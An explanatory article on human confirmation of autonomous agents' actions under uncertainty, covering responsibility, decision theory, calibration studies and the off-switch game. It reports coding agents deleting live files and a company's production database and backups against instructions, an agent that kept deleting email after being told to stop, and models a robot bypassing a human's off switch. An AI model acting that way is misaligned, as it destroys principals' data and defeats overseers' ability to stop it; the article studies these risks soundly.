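# Human confirmation and responsibility when autonomous agents act on uncertain information

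## What confirmation is, and four kinds of responsibility

An autonomous agent is a machine system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with some freedom over the steps. Many recent agents combine a large language model, which is a program trained on text to produce text, with tools for running commands, editing files or sending messages. The agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose goal it pursues, and often has to act without knowing everything relevant to the action. A common precaution is confirmation, which is a request for a person, the approver, to allow or refuse one specified action before the agent carries it out. Confirmation can prevent harm, since the approver may spot a mistake. It can also change who is responsible for harm that still occurs, and it can have either effect without the other.

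### A folder that is probably a spare copy

Suppose someone tells an agent to free disk space, and the agent finds a large folder that is probably a spare copy of another one. Deleting a spare copy is worth +1, deleting the only copy is worth -100, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. One mistake cancels a hundred successful deletions, so deleting the folder is better on average than leaving it alone only if the agent is slightly more than 99 per cent sure that it is a spare copy.

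In these payoffs, the only uncertainty is about the state of the world, namely whether a second copy exists. The agent can often resolve it by looking, for instance by comparing the files one by one.

An agent may also be unsure what its action will do. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a coding agent that was clearing out an old test environment when it came across 614 Windows "junctions", entries that look like folders but point to another place on the disk. The clean-up followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files. The story rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, a coding agent made a single call to a cloud provider in April 2026 that destroyed the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Business Today's *It took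 9 seconds* (2026) reprinted a message in which the agent attributed this to a guess that deleting a volume of the staging system, a test copy, would affect only staging. Both outlets rely on the founder's posts, and text that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action, so the case serves here only as an illustration.

The agent may also be uncertain about what the principal wants, which it can't determine by inspecting the disk. The principal may be keeping two copies on purpose in case a disk fails, or may have meant old installers and temporary files when asking for more space.

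Each of these doubts affects the payoffs. If deleted files go to a bin from which the principal can restore them, the loss of 100 shrinks to a minor inconvenience. If the principal wanted the spare copy, the gain of 1 becomes a loss. A person can also help more with some of these doubts than with others. Principals know their own wishes better than any agent does, but they may have forgotten whether a second copy exists, and few of them could predict what a delete command does to a junction. A "yes" from the approver nevertheless covers all three.

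### Ways of involving a person

Confirmation is one of several arrangements that people loosely call keeping a human in the loop. These arrangements differ in what the person sees, when they see it, and what happens if they don't respond.

| Form | What the person sees | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | One proposed action: "Delete this folder?" | Before the action | The folder stays |
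| Clarification | A question about a fact or preference: "Do you have another copy of these files?" | Before the agent settles on an action | It depends on the design: the agent waits, or goes by its own estimate |
| Monitoring with a power to stop | A running display or log of the agent's activity | During the action, or in a short delay before it | The deletion goes ahead |
| Review afterwards | A record of what the agent did | After the action | The result stands |

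Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes how a user confirms an action. In Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say yes and turn off further prompts for commands of that form, or say no. Some prompts also offer to switch to an automatic mode. A "no" without a comment ends the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working.

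The approver sees a command and a label in this prompt, and has to work out the consequences alone. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Choosing the option to stop further questions saves a rule that, for shell commands, also applies in later sessions throughout the same code repository. The person never sees the actions this rule allows, so choosing that option is closer to delegation than to confirmation. Claude Code's terminal sessions now start by default in automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. No person takes part in that check, so it is not confirmation in the sense defined above.

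Something also has to trigger the request for confirmation. Claude Code enforces its permission rules in software outside the model, so a rule that deletions need approval applies even when the model has no doubts. These rules match the text of a command, however, and can miss the same program invoked in another form. A written instruction depends on the agent following it. The PocketOS agent, by its own message, had been instructed never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. When the agent's own judgement is the trigger, confirmation fails if the agent is confident and wrong. For example, an agent that puts the chance of a spare copy at 99.9 per cent sees no reason to ask.

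An agent seeking clarification asks for information rather than approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In its example, an agent writing a research report may ask a user acting as consultant what the report should achieve. With the user as approver, the agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks for a yes or no. The consultant supplies information, but the agent still makes the choice. So a principal who says "I think there is another copy on the old laptop" has vouched for that belief but has not approved a deletion. Feng and colleagues stress that the user's role is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step.

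Under monitoring, unlike confirmation, the agent goes ahead if the person says nothing. At the far end of the same scale, the observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The switch helps only if the person can use it before the harm is done, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds by the founder's account. The switch also has to work, and TechRadar mentions an agent that kept deleting and archiving a researcher's email after she told it to stop. Reviewing an action afterwards can't prevent it, but the person can still restore the folder if the deletion is reversible, and the review can lead to a better rule for next time.

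In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make these distinctions exact using the theory of computation. They model an AI system as a machine that may at certain points send a question to an "oracle", the human, and continue with the answer. A query counts as real only if the answer could change the machine's output, and stopping the machine does not count as an output. In "trivial monitoring", the system makes no real queries. In an "endpoint action", it makes exactly one, and the answer is the output. In an "involved interaction", it makes more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. Their example is a route planner. The driver may accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or start with "I want to visit my sibling" and, after a series of questions, be advised to take the train.

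By this test, a plain yes-or-no confirmation of the deletion is trivial monitoring, because the approver can prevent the deletion but cannot steer the agent to any other result. A refusal with a reason is more useful, because the agent can then look for space elsewhere. However, the model leaves out time. Its oracle answers instantly, which makes confirmation equivalent to a stop button. In the folder case, the outcome may depend entirely on what happens when nobody answers.

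### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The idea of a person who approves or vetoes a machine's proposals is older than language models. It comes from research on supervisory control, in which a human sets goals, watches, and intervenes when necessary while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. This suits remote machinery because a slow connection delays the operator's orders but doesn't disrupt the fast feedback, which the machine handles locally. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated levels of automation to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

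*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a nine-level version for aviation. At level 4, the computer recommends one way to do the task. At level 5, which is confirmation, it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7, it acts first and informs the human afterwards, if at all. If the human is away and doesn't respond, the folder is kept at level 5 but deleted at level 6. The scale doesn't include clarification, because its levels describe what the computer offers or does, not what it needs to find out from the human.

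*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces a single scale of automation with several. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision, and lets designers automate each function to a different degree. In the folder example, the agent lists the files, infers that they are duplicates and selects deletion. The approver comes in between the decision and its execution, after the agent has done everything that could reveal the mistake. Unless approvers open the folder themselves, everything they know about it comes from the agent.

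### Role, cause, blame and liability

Sheridan also asked how far pilots and controllers are responsible when events go wrong in such systems, and called for clear guidelines on who has authority and who has responsibility. This is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in 1968 with the story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* sets out the senses Hart drew from the story. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was a duty of his post. He was responsible for the loss because he caused it, though he said the winter storms did. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts held him responsible, meaning that he faced punishment and damages.

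*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses a closely related list for people who work with machines: role, causal, legal and moral responsibility. In this list, Hart's capacity responsibility, illustrated by the captain's sanity, becomes a condition of moral responsibility.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post or task. In a June 2026 version of its security page for Claude Code, Anthropic explicitly assigned users such a duty: "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." The legal scholar Peter Cane argues that role responsibility rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. If he is right, an approver who is given the power to refuse also acquires the duty to check, whether or not they are able to check.

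Causal responsibility is the degree to which a party's choices determined the outcome, whether or not the party deserves blame. In Johnson's example, a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack has caused the accident but may not be to blame for it.

A person is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it, or to demand their reasons. According to Johnson, blame usually requires that the person could understand and control the behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm.

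Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. It often follows from fault but can arise without it. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

Suppose the agent asks, "Delete the spare copy of Photos to free 40 GB?" The approver clicks yes, and it was the only copy. The approver has role responsibility, because approving the deletion was part of their role. If the contract puts losses from approved actions on the user, the approver or the approver's employer is also liable. Causal responsibility is harder to assign. In one sense the approver caused the loss, since a refusal would have saved the photographs. But if this approver says yes to every tidy-looking request and has no other source of information, their part in the process makes almost no difference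 to which folders survive. An approver who opened the folder, searched for the second copy and then misjudged what was there would have had the same role responsibility and liability, but far more influence on the outcome.

Whether it is fair to blame the person who confirmed depends on facts that the click does not record, such as whether a check would have taken ten seconds or an afternoon, and how many other requests came in that day. It is fair to blame someone who could easily have checked and did not bother, but harder to justify blaming someone whose only evidence was the word "spare" in the agent's own question.

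Douer and Meyer give several reasons why role responsibility and causal responsibility can differ. The person may lack the authority to take the actions the role calls for. The machine may be too opaque for the person to use the authority they have. Chance in the machine and its surroundings may also outweigh the person's actions, so that even full authority barely changes the likelihood of an outcome. In any of these cases, they observe, the person may still bear full legal responsibility for an outcome they contributed very little to.

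This possibility is the main complaint of critics of human oversight. Chiodo and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Ben Green, who found that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms generally fail to fix the algorithms' basic flaws, while lending them legitimacy and protecting vendors and agencies from accountability. Madeleine Elish calls the person who absorbs the blame in such arrangements the "moral crumple zone". The complaint could be right about some systems and wrong about others, and a confirmation could both prevent some losses and leave the approver with an unfair share of the blame for the rest. To test whether confirmation reduces harm or mainly moves the blame, we could compare an agent that deletes files on its own estimate with the same agent when it has to ask first. If about as many only copies are lost either way, asking has changed little except who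 is blamed.

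## From uncertain perception to a choice of action

How much human confirmation adds depends on how well the agent would have chosen alone. Decision theory divides that choice into steps. The agent uses an observation to form a belief, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world. It then calculates the expected utility of each action, which is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities, and takes the action with the highest. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar steps for agents that operate computers or robots, and adds a final step of verifying what the action did. Of the 64 benchmarks it examines, only five explicitly test whether an agent can anticipate the effects of an action, and only three test verification. A low score on the others rarely shows which step failed.

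### Updating a belief

The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by its states, actions and observations, plus three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′. The agent cannot observe the state directly. In their opening example, a robot in an office building may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, without knowing which.

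After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The agent adjusts its old probabilities for the expected effects of the action, then multiplies the probability of each resulting state by how likely the observation would be in that state. It divides the results by the overall probability of the observation so that they add up to one.

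In the folder example, checking the files doesn't change them, so only the weighting matters. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 2 to 1 that the folder is a spare copy. It runs a check that returns "match" for 95% of spare copies and 10% of other folders. A match is therefore 9.5 times as likely if the folder is a spare copy, so it raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Deleting is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the agent should leave the folder alone. Deleting breaks even when p − 100(1 − p) = 0, where p is the probability of a spare copy, which gives the threshold of just over 99%.

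A better hit rate would hardly help, because even if the check recognised every spare copy, a match would bring the odds to only 20 to 1. The false-match rate would have to fall from 10% to below about 1.9% before a single match could justify deletion.

Kaelbling and colleagues make no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, so asking the principal is one more action, which carries a penalty and returns an observation. They also note that the belief gives the true probabilities only because it comes from a correct model of the world. If the 10% false-match rate comes from tests on holiday photographs, but this folder holds successive drafts of a manuscript, the 95% may be badly wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

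### How uncertainty gets lost

Some systems pass only the most likely label from one component to the next. If the component that runs the check passes on only "spare copy", the component that chooses the action will value deletion at +1, because it will leave out the 5% probability that accounted for the whole expected loss. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) gives an example with cameras that track automated vehicles. If the vehicles are most likely in a zone that no camera covers, every choice of camera looks equally good, and the system may pick a distant zone over the neighbouring ones where the vehicles could well be.

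An agent also loses useful information if it discards its history. In a small example by Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands in a corridor of four squares, which all look alike except for the goal. It moves east twice, each move works 90% of the time, and it doesn't see the goal. Its belief that it is in the easternmost square rises from 33% to 45% and then 74%, although it sees the same thing each time. An agent that acted only on its latest view would have learned nothing. The software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a comparable flaw, since it dropped her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

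The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent repeats the check, gets a second match and multiplies the odds by 9.5 again. The odds become 180.5 to 1, a probability of 99.4%, and the expected value of deletion appears to rise to +0.44. This is correct if the errors of the two checks are independent. But if the check goes wrong because it compares only file names and sizes, repeating it will produce the same error. The second match was then certain after the first, so the belief should stay at 95% and the expected value of deletion at −4.05.

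Errors also build up over a long task. If each of fifty independent steps has a 99% chance of success, all fifty will succeed only about 60% of the time. An agent that asks for confirmation only when a single step looks doubtful might never ask during such a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against relying on multiplying the steps' probabilities in this way, because an early mistake can affect every later decision. When success so far makes the next success more likely, which the survey expects of agents, multiplying gives too low a figure. With 99% at every step, the true figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 99%, if they always fail together. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes a long task look too risky, just as it makes repeated evidence look too strong.

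### Planning as if doubt will vanish

Even an agent with a sound belief can plan badly with it. Solving a POMDP exactly is very hard in general, because the agent has to plan over every belief it might come to hold. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut known as QMDP. It scores each action like this:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

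Here V(s′) is the value of state s′ to an agent that can see the state, and γ discounts later payoffs. The formula uses the whole belief for the present step, so the agent doesn't make the mistake of acting only on the most likely label. But *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that the formula assumes all uncertainty disappears after that step.

Suppose the agent in the folder example can also compare the files byte by byte, which reveals whether deletion is safe but carries a penalty of 0.1. With no discounting, QMDP assigns a value of −4.05 to deleting now. It assigns 0.95 to waiting, because it assumes the agent will know by the next turn whether deletion is safe and will delete only if it is. The comparison leads to the same future, so its value is 0.95 minus the penalty, or 0.85. The agent therefore waits. It receives no new information, so its belief stays at 95%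 and it waits again on the next turn for the same reason. QMDP's value for the comparison is correct, but waiting actually yields nothing.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) concludes that planners of this type have no incentive to gain information. By the same reasoning, a QMDP agent would never ask its principal a question if asking carried any penalty. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) adds that any reduction in uncertainty under such a policy is incidental. The shortcut is fast, though, and should do little harm where observations arrive regardless of what the agent does, as with a camera that is always on.

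### Stated confidence and actual success

Language-model agents seldom keep an explicit table of beliefs, but a designer can usually prompt the model to write a confidence number, such as "90% sure". These numbers are calibrated if they match the actual success rates, so that about 90% of the cases rated 90% turn out well. Calibrated numbers may still fail to separate successes from failures. For example, a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

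In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then inspect the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. All three models' estimates were far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It settled nine of the 87 that were suitable for the analysis. This design probably exaggerates the gap between confidence and success, because selecting a model's highest estimates also selects its overestimates. By contrast, in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models an easier task, a quiz on reading charts, and two of the three shown here were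 nearly always right.

| Study | Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Programming, judged after the work | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Same | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open conjectures, judged beforehand | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |
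| Sánchez | Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Sánchez | Same | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Sánchez | Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |

Overconfidence is common but not universal. On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident, and two models scored better than the human tester, though a single tester is weak evidence for a comparison. Much of the difference between studies seems to come from task difficulty, because models' stated confidence changes less with difficulty than their success rate does. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had models estimate their chances of success before attempting command-line tasks. On the harder of two benchmarks, every model lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell. The large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points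 and two small models by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

These numbers matter because agents appear to act on them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that about half were within the model's ability. Given their own estimates of their chance of success, the models chose roughly as expected-utility theory recommends. But the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting them and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to around half by the fifth contract and earned more, although it had become no better at telling which contracts it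 could complete.

Overconfidence on average is fairly easy to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to its actual results, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and success rate) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of correction rescales the estimates without reordering them, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The corrected agent would give nearly every piece of work a confidence near 35%, so a rule to ask whenever confidence is below 99% would make it ask every time. Prompting the models to look for bugs also lowered their confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on good and bad code. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad code, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

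Training may do more to make an agent's confidence reliable. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the final outcome of its tasks in a text simulation of a household. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence helped identify which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less useful for separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such confidence could flag a risky clean-up job for a person to review, but it might not identify which deletion will go wrong.

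None of these studies shows that an agent's "99%" is reliable enough for deciding whether to delete the folder. Most of them measured success at a whole task, which differs from the chance that one folder has a copy. Estimates near 100% are also very hard to test, because an agent would need about 300 correct deletions in a row before an observer could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, only one problem got an estimate of 90% or more, and the model failed to solve it.

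### Choosing when the probabilities are in doubt

An agent that doesn't trust its probabilities can assign probabilities to the models that produced them. Before running the check, it might give equal weight to two models, one in which the check's errors are independent and one in which they share a fault. After two matches, the chance of a spare copy is 99.4% under the independent model and 95% under the shared-fault model. Two agreeing results are slightly more likely under a shared fault, so the agent shifts some weight to that model, and its combined estimate is 97.1%. Deletion is then worth about −1.9. It would be justified only if the agent ended up about 90% sure that the errors were independent.

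This method still uses expected utility, and the agent can go on learning which account is right. The main objection is that the weights may be no better founded than the probabilities they were meant to correct. Nobody measured the even split between the two accounts, for example. And if the check has a third fault that neither account covers, averaging will not reveal it.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set of probability distributions, without having to say how likely each one is, and calculates each action's expected utility under every distribution. The decision-maker then chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. With a range from 95% to 99.4%, the lowest expected utility is −4.05 for deleting the folder and 0 for leaving it, so the agent leaves it.

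The usual complaint about this rule is that it is too pessimistic, because a single distribution in the set can decide the matter. If the probabilities ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%, deletion would be worth between −0.11 and +0.90, and the agent would still refuse. A defender can reply that the set need only include the distributions the decision-maker takes seriously, not every conceivable one. That is fair, but it leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever draws up the set. The rule also doesn't always favour inaction, because leaving the folder alone can have a bad worst case too, such as a full disk bringing down a hospital's booking system.

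In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about whether to build on unspoilt land, pointed out that an irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on better information that may arrive later. Keeping both options open therefore has a value that a simple comparison of today's expected payoffs misses. Suppose the agent is 99.5% sure that a spare copy exists, and a backup log that will settle the question arrives tomorrow. Deleting now is worth 0.495, which is above the threshold. Waiting for the log and deleting only if a spare copy exists is worth 0.995, minus the loss from a day's delay. Waiting for a conclusive answer beats deleting now unless the loss from delay exceeds 100(1 − p), the expected loss from deleting the only copy.

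The same reasoning favours actions that the principal can undo. If having to restore a folder from the bin counts as a loss of 1 instead of 100, the confidence threshold drops from 99% to 50%, and moving the folder at 95% confidence has an expected value of +0.90. An agent with poor calibration is far safer under the lower threshold because it no longer has to tell 95% from 99%.

Reversible actions often have drawbacks that these figures leave out. Files in the bin still take up space, so the principal gains that space only when someone empties the bin, which is the same irreversible decision made later. Waiting has extra value only if new information arrives and somebody uses it. It can also close off options, as when a disk fills up overnight and a program loses work it could not save.

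## When asking is worth its cost, and what a fallible answer is worth

In the folder example, the agent can also ask the principal whether another copy exists. Asking takes up the principal's time, so the agent has to weigh that time against what it stands to gain from the answer. Decision theorists worked out how to do this in the 1960s, mainly for business decisions. Their method is simple if the answer is certain to be right, but becomes harder if the principal may be mistaken, may not reply, or may give permission without knowing anything about the folder.

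### The value of an answer

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) developed the theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book meant to make utility and subjective probability usable in business. The value of information is the difference between two quantities:

value of information = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now

To value a question, the agent works out its best action for each answer it might get and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of its best action without asking. If no answer would change the agent's action, the question is worth nothing. Before the cost of asking, the value can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer.

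Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the folder is a spare copy, and interrupting the principal costs 0.2. Without an answer, its best action is to leave the folder alone, which is worth 0. A principal who is always right would say yes 95% of the time, and the agent would then gain 1 by deleting the folder. The other 5% of the time, it would leave the folder and lose nothing. The answer is therefore worth 0.95, or 0.75 after subtracting the cost of asking. Lecture slides from Linköping University define this difference as the net gain and note that the value and the cost must be in the same unit. Someone therefore has to decide how bad an interruption is compared with losing a photo album.

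If the agent is 99.9% sure, deleting the folder without asking is worth 0.899. A perfect answer would raise this to 0.999, but the gain of 0.1 is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should delete the folder without asking. It shouldn't ask if it is only 10% sure either, because the answer would probably be to leave the folder alone, which it was going to do anyway.

*The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what any investigation is worth, because no real answer can be worth more than a perfect one. If asking costs more than a perfect answer would be worth, the agent needn't estimate how reliable the principal is. The agent should also consider alternatives to asking, such as the byte-by-byte comparison, which costs half as much and shows just as surely whether a copy exists.

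The choice of question can matter more than the decision to ask. Howard (1983), a collection of papers on decision analysis, includes a problem about a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96 to this, while learning its own cost exactly would add only 1/96, even though its own cost seems the natural thing to investigate. Knowing the cost would only move the best bid within the range from 1 to 1.5.

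Information that is valuable on average can still do harm in a particular case. Knowing the rival's bid has a 1/16 chance of leading the company to win a contract that costs more to perform than it pays. The value of a question therefore has to be judged over many uses, and one bad result doesn't prove that asking was a mistake.

### Why a fixed confidence threshold fails

In a simple design, the agent asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level, such as 99%. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002) describes an early rule of this type, under which the agent gives up control whenever its uncertainty is high. The paper contrasts it with a 1999 rule from Eric Horvitz and two colleagues that takes the stakes into account, because the agent transfers control only if doing so has a higher expected utility than deciding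 alone.

Let p be the probability that the action is right, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a perfect answer. Asking is better than acting if (1 − p)L is greater than c, and better than doing nothing if pG is greater than c. The agent should therefore ask when p is between c/G and 1 − c/L. For G = 1 and c = 0.2, this range depends on L as follows.

| What a wrong deletion does | Loss | Ask if confidence is between |
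|---|---|---|
| Puts a needed folder in the bin | 1 | 20% and 80% |
| Destroys the only copy of a folder | 100 | 20% and 99.8% |
| Destroys a company's customer database | 10,000 | 20% and 99.998% |

Suppose an agent always asks for confirmation when it is less than 99% sure and never when it is more than 99% sure. If it is 95% sure that it should move a folder to the bin, it will interrupt the principal, although acting without asking is worth 0.90 and asking only 0.75. If it is 99.9% sure that it should delete the customer database, it will do so without asking, at an expected loss of about 9.

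A fixed threshold does suit some tasks. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can "reject" a doubtful case instead of guessing. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of t, the machine should reject a case when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds t. The threshold can stay the same for every character because every error carries the same penalty. An agent that deletes files and databases has to recalculate its equivalent of t, which is c/L, for each action.

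### When the principal doesn't reply

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejection, which works when a clerk can review the rejected cases later, but an agent may have to act before anyone replies. Scerri and colleagues faced this problem with Electric Elves, a system that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings and ordered meals, among other tasks. The hardest decision it regularly made was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time.

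The first version of Friday learned from its user's choices when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third correctly applied a rule it had learned and delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

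Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence. For example, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time, and decide for itself only if there was still no reply. The expected utility of putting an entity e in charge of the decision is

EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision, and W(t) is the cost of having waited. Further terms cover taking control back and changing the schedule. The users also wanted guarantees, so the team let them forbid or require particular actions whatever the calculation recommended.

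For the folder, the value of asking depends heavily on what the agent does if nobody replies. Suppose the agent is 95% sure, any reply from the principal is correct, and delay itself does no harm. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a reply is above about 21% when the agent leaves the folder alone without a reply, but that chance must be above 85% when the agent deletes it. At a 50% chance of a reply, asking is worth +0.28 in the first case and −1.75 in the second.

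### The off-switch game

An agent that can act without asking may also be able to prevent a person from stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether it would have any reason to do so if its only aim was to benefit that person. In their model, a robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

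- It can act at once and bypass the human, which gives U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.

A rational human allows the action only if U is not negative, so waiting gives whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

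Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is then at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the folder example at 95%, Δ is 0.95, the same as the value of a perfect answer, because the human's choice reveals whether U is positive.

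The result holds only if the human's choice depends on U. Suppose instead that the robot has a fixed chance of being allowed to act, whatever U is, as it would if the only thing that could stop it were a random event such as a lightning strike. Waiting is then worth a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. The same is true when an approver says yes to nine requests in ten without reading them, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for that approver's answer.

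People who do read the request also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. To model less extreme cases, they assume that the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

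Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's choices tracking U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it just as often but at random. Deferring is worthwhile only if the first term is larger, which is more likely when the robot is very uncertain and the human is fairly reliable.

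In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was less useful when its designer made it more uncertain than its evidence warranted so that it would always defer. The loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Their model of human error is too optimistic for the folder example, however. In it, the human is always more likely than not to refuse a harmful action, and becomes more reliable as the harm grows. With β set to 1, the human would wrongly refuse about 27% of correct deletions but would almost never allow the loss of an only copy. An approver who sees only the words "spare copy" may make the opposite errors. They don't know that 100 is at stake, so the size of the loss can't make them more careful.

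*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns what the human wants. In its example, the robot estimates a human's taste from their comparisons of risottos with different amounts of butter. It then makes a new recipe, keeps the old one, or lets the human decide. A robot that is uncertain of the human's taste should always defer to a rational human, but only in some cases to a human who sometimes errs. A robot that is certain should never defer to a human who sometimes errs, and if messages carry a penalty, it should never defer even to a rational human.

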